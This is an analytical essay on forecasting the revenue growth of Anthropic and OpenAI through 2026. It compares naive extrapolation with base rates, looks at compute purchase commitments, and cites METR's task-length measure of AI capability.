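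The usage part can fall as quickly as it rose, because customers pay for what they use. Anthropic warns in its filing that the figure can swing with holidays and may include money from customers it later finds to have broken its rules.

Outsiders know less about OpenAI's run rate. In October 2026 the company told investors that its September figure was $20 billion below the $70 billion it had indicated earlier (The Irish Times, *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication*, 2026). OpenAI declined to explain how it calculates the figure, and companies may annualize revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day (Forlini, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, 2026).

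The two companies also count sales through cloud platforms differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for access to a model and the provider keeps $30, Anthropic records $100 of revenue, while OpenAI would record $70. Anthropic therefore looks larger than it would under OpenAI's method, but its growth rate isn't distorted as long as the share of its sales that goes through cloud platforms stays about the same.

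### Results so far

In 2025 Anthropic's run rate grew 9x, from $1 billion to $9 billion. Naively extrapolating that multiplier gave $81 billion for the end of 2026, and Anthropic got there two months early. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company's own goal for the end of 2026 was $20 billion to $26 billion, less than a third of the extrapolated figure. No base rate would have come near the result either.

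The same method worked for OpenAI until the autumn. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) tested whether one constant growth rate fitted the data better than a rate that changed once, with a penalty for the extra complexity. The better fit was a change at the end of 2023, from 13.8x a year to 3.2x. At 3.2x a year, revenue of $13 billion in August 2025 would have grown to about $42 billion a year later, and the actual figure was just over $40 billion.

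The earlier trend pointed to a run rate of $61 billion for OpenAI by the end of November 2026. Forlini, citing a Wall Street Journal report, puts the actual figure at roughly $50 billion, about the same as two months earlier and about 20% below what the company had expected internally. That implies an internal target of about $62 billion, so OpenAI's planners, whatever method they used, overestimated by about as much as naive extrapolation did.

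It was OpenAI's second reported miss of the year. In April the same newspaper reported that the company had missed revenue goals. *OpenAI's bad week misses the point, says tech analyst Gene Munster* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes Munster, an investor, objecting that the goals may have been stretch targets. His firm owns a stake in OpenAI, but the objection is reasonable, because a company can miss an ambitious target and still grow very fast. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

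Adding the two companies' figures removes the effect of customers switching between them. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye 2026, Epoch AI) does this up to August. The last row of this table updates the sum with Anthropic's October figure and $50 billion for OpenAI.

| Period | Combined run rate at the start | At the end | Growth at a yearly pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $6.5 billion | 3.1x |
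| 2025 | $6.5 billion | $30 billion | 4.7x |
| January to March 2026 | $30 billion | $55 billion | 11x |
| April to July 2026 | $55 billion | $105 billion | 7x |
| August to October 2026 | $105 billion | $131 billion | 2.4x |

The dates and amounts are approximate, so the 2026 rows are only a rough guide. Still, the combined run rate doubled in about four months during the spring and summer, and would take about nine months to double at the autumn's pace. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's quarterly revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Growth of 47% a quarter still compounds to 4.6x a year.

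Forecasts based on a few months of growth depend heavily on which months are used. Anthropic's run rate was reportedly $65 billion at the end of July, about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion at the end of October. If it kept growing at October's rate of 14% a month, it would reach about $394 billion in a year. At the average pace of August and September it would reach about $138 billion, and at the average pace of all three months about $195 billion.

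### The growth each forecast still needs

OpenAI has missed its recent targets but is ahead of the forecast that looked impossible in 2025. Based on its third-quarter figure and reported run rates, its 2026 revenue should be about $33 billion. The three-year plan that Epoch AI examined projected about $30 billion for 2026, while steady growth of 108% a year from 2024 would have required only $16 billion that year.

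| OpenAI's forecast | Growth needed when OpenAI made it | Growth needed from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion in 2028 | 97% a year | 74% a year |
| $145 billion in 2029 | 108% a year | 64% a year |
| $200 billion in 2030 | 73% a year | 57% a year |

A pause in growth would undo some of this progress. If revenue stays at $50 billion a year through 2027, it will have to grow 70% a year for the next two years to reach the 2029 forecast.

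Growth of 64% a year for three years from $33 billion has one recent precedent. Nvidia's yearly sales rose from $27 billion to $216 billion in the three years to January 2026, or 100% a year. But this isn't independent evidence, because Nvidia sells chips to the AI companies and to the cloud firms that supply them, so its sales depend partly on how much those companies expect to grow.

Mauboussin and Callahan recommend Bayes' theorem for updating a base rate. OpenAI is ahead of schedule, but how much that raises its chance of success depends on how often companies that eventually fail are also well ahead after two years, which nobody knows. Suppose OpenAI started with a 0.13% chance of reaching $145 billion, the higher of the two ceilings from the rule of three, and that every company that eventually meets such a forecast is well ahead after two years. If one in 100 of the companies that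 fail is also ahead at that point, OpenAI's chance rises to 12%. If only one in 1,000 is, it rises to 57%. The historical record can't settle which rate is closer, because hardly any company of OpenAI's size has ever grown 9x in two years.

Anthropic gives no forecast in its filing and warns that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, but its share price still implies a forecast. In November the company sold shares at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year for ten years, and that by then the company keeps a quarter of its sales as profit and is worth 20 times that profit. Sales would have to grow 25% a year to reach about $780 billion, 9.6 times the October run rate. In early December the shares traded 45% higher, which raises the required growth to 30% a year.

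These rates are much lower than Anthropic's recent growth, but no company with more than $50 billion in sales in the record that Mauboussin and colleagues compiled grew more than 20% a year after inflation for ten years. Justifying the share price would require much slower growth than the company has now, but sustained for much longer than any company that size has managed.

### A spurt or a new pattern

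You and Bye offer two interpretations of the numbers up to August, one of which is that 2026 was a spurt. AI systems that write and test software on their own became good enough for everyday use in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and companies rushed to buy them. OpenAI had a similar spurt after it launched ChatGPT. It took in about $28 million in 2022, and its run rate passed $1 billion in 2023. Then its growth fell to about 3x a year.

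In the other reading, each improvement in AI opens up a new kind of work, so AI does not follow the path of earlier technologies. Growth from more people adopting what already exists runs out within a few years, but improvements to the models can keep adding growth for as long as they continue. If each new level of ability starts its own S-curve of adoption, the total can stay close to exponential for a long time, as it did when chipmakers replaced one manufacturing method with the next.

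If the two companies' revenue keeps growing 3x a year, or about 10x every two years, it will go from $105 billion to about $105 trillion in six years, which is close to the size of the world economy today. You and Bye call this calculation very naive and don't offer it as a forecast. Like the test that ruled out a decade of yearly doubling for Nvidia, it compares projected revenue with a ceiling, but this ceiling might rise. If AI did enough of the world's work to earn that much, world output would probably be much larger. So either growth slows sharply within about six years or AI transforms the economy.

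The figures since August fit a spurt better. A common rule of thumb for software companies, based on data from the investment firm ICONIQ, is that the growth rate drops by a third to a half each time revenue doubles. Under this rule, OpenAI, which was growing 3.2x a year at $13 billion in August 2025, would reach $52 billion between December 2026 and February 2027. It was at $50 billion at the end of November, so despite its size, it is growing much like an ordinary fast-growing software company.

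Anthropic has grown faster than the same rule predicts. Starting from 9x a year at $9 billion, it should have reached $72 billion between February and May 2027, but it got there at the start of October 2026. This is partly because Anthropic was taking business from OpenAI, which can't continue indefinitely, and partly because it sells mainly to companies whose programmers use a lot of computing. The number of customers paying it at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to about 11,900 in a year.

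Competition is also starting to push prices down, as it usually does. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Forlini mentions well-received new models from Google and Amazon, and customers can switch between models fairly easily. Lower prices might enlarge the market, as they did for solar panels, but the same two companies might not keep their share of it.

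*the tables have turned on ai sceptics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no chart of AI revenue can settle the matter, because extrapolating without a causal explanation "is not empiricism". That is right about the next six years but too strong as a general rule, since extrapolation without an explanation seems to have predicted Anthropic's 2026 revenue better than anyone with a theory did.

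### Buying computing power years ahead

The growth rate matters more to AI companies than to most others because they have to decide how much computing power to buy long before they know how much they can sell. Data centers take years to build, and suppliers want commitments first.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the danger of extrapolating in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Anthropic's revenue had been growing 10x a year, so he could have assumed it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and bought computing power to match. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He had told Fortune in December 2025 that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", a remark Fortune (2026) reprinted when Anthropic's run rate hit $47 billion.

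Suppose a company with $100 billion in revenue orders computing power two years ahead and plans to spend half its revenue on it. If it expects to grow 3x a year, it forecasts $900 billion in revenue and commits to spending $450 billion a year. If it then grows only 2x a year, its revenue is $400 billion, less than its computing bill alone, which could bankrupt it. The opposite mistake is less dangerous. If the company expects 2x growth and commits to $200 billion, but demand reaches $900 billion, it can serve less than half of that demand and has to turn customers away or rent more capacity at short notice.

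Anthropic ordered too little computing power in advance and rented more for short periods, which costs significantly more than capacity under multi-year deals. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss, which followed a profit of $974 million, to these rentals. The loss is a slightly misleading measure of their effect because it also includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, which is more than the whole loss. Anthropic's adjusted profit margin excludes those charges, and it still fell from 19% to 15%, largely because of the rented capacity.

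In the interview, Amodei was explaining why Anthropic bought cautiously. Since then it has committed to spend about $895 billion, 11 times its October run rate, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated computing payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale.

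OpenAI reportedly plans to spend about $600 billion on computing, which Roytburg writes only makes sense if revenue keeps roughly doubling every year. Munster replies that the contracts depend on OpenAI's growth, so a slower company would owe less. That would protect OpenAI by passing the risk to its suppliers. On the day of the April report, Oracle's shares fell about 5%, and shares of CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, fell 7%. OpenAI now expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, compared with published estimates of about $17 billion a year ago. It has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate.

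Large technology companies are betting on the same growth. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026), although the total includes leases of up to 30 years and some spending unrelated to AI. Amazon and Alphabet also own large stakes in Anthropic, which spends some of the money they invest on their cloud services. Ehsan points out that this makes it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without the investment.

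Executives may make large commitments without believing the forecasts behind them. Mauboussin and Callahan suggest that some announcements are meant to scare off rivals, a strategy that the business scholar Michael Porter described in 1980. A company that claims most of the future capacity hopes competitors will decide not to build. If they build anyway, everyone ends up with too much capacity, as the telecom carriers did with fiber.

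Data centers could also be finished late. In economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg's database of 16,000 large projects, 48% came in on budget and only 8.5% were both on budget and on time. Data centers built from standard modules should do better than one-off projects such as tunnels, but they need power connections and chips that are in short supply. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wants to know how much of Anthropic's capacity for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction. A delay would slow the company's revenue even if demand grew as forecast, because it can't sell services it lacks the computers to run.

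### The length of tasks AI can do

The view that AI companies' revenue growth is a new pattern depends on their models continuing to improve. The best-known measure of that improvement comes from METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, mostly in software, then gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve of success rate against the time a task takes a person. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

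That horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and reached about one hour with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The paper extrapolated that within five years AI would do many software tasks that take people a month. At that rate, three more doublings would bring the horizon to eight hours in November 2026.

Progress was faster than that. In February 2026 METR first put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, nine months before the trend was due to reach eight hours. The estimate was very rough (6 to 98 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. The 2025 paper had also noted a faster recent trend, with the horizon doubling about every four months in 2024 and 2025. Extending that trend gave eight hours for February 2026, much closer to METR's estimate.

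In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. So far, extrapolating the earlier trend would have underestimated their progress on this measure. But a model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, and METR's tasks are tidier than most real work.

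Experts underestimated AI progress too. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI specialists put the chance of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6%, and forecasters with excellent track records put it at 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Like the forecasts for competition math problems, these were too low because people expected fast progress to slow sooner than it did.

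Better models don't guarantee any one company more revenue. OpenAI's run rate was flat from September to November, while AI models in general kept improving. Several early testers disliked OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, and one recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. A forecaster who predicted AI models' abilities perfectly could still have overestimated OpenAI's autumn sales by a fifth.
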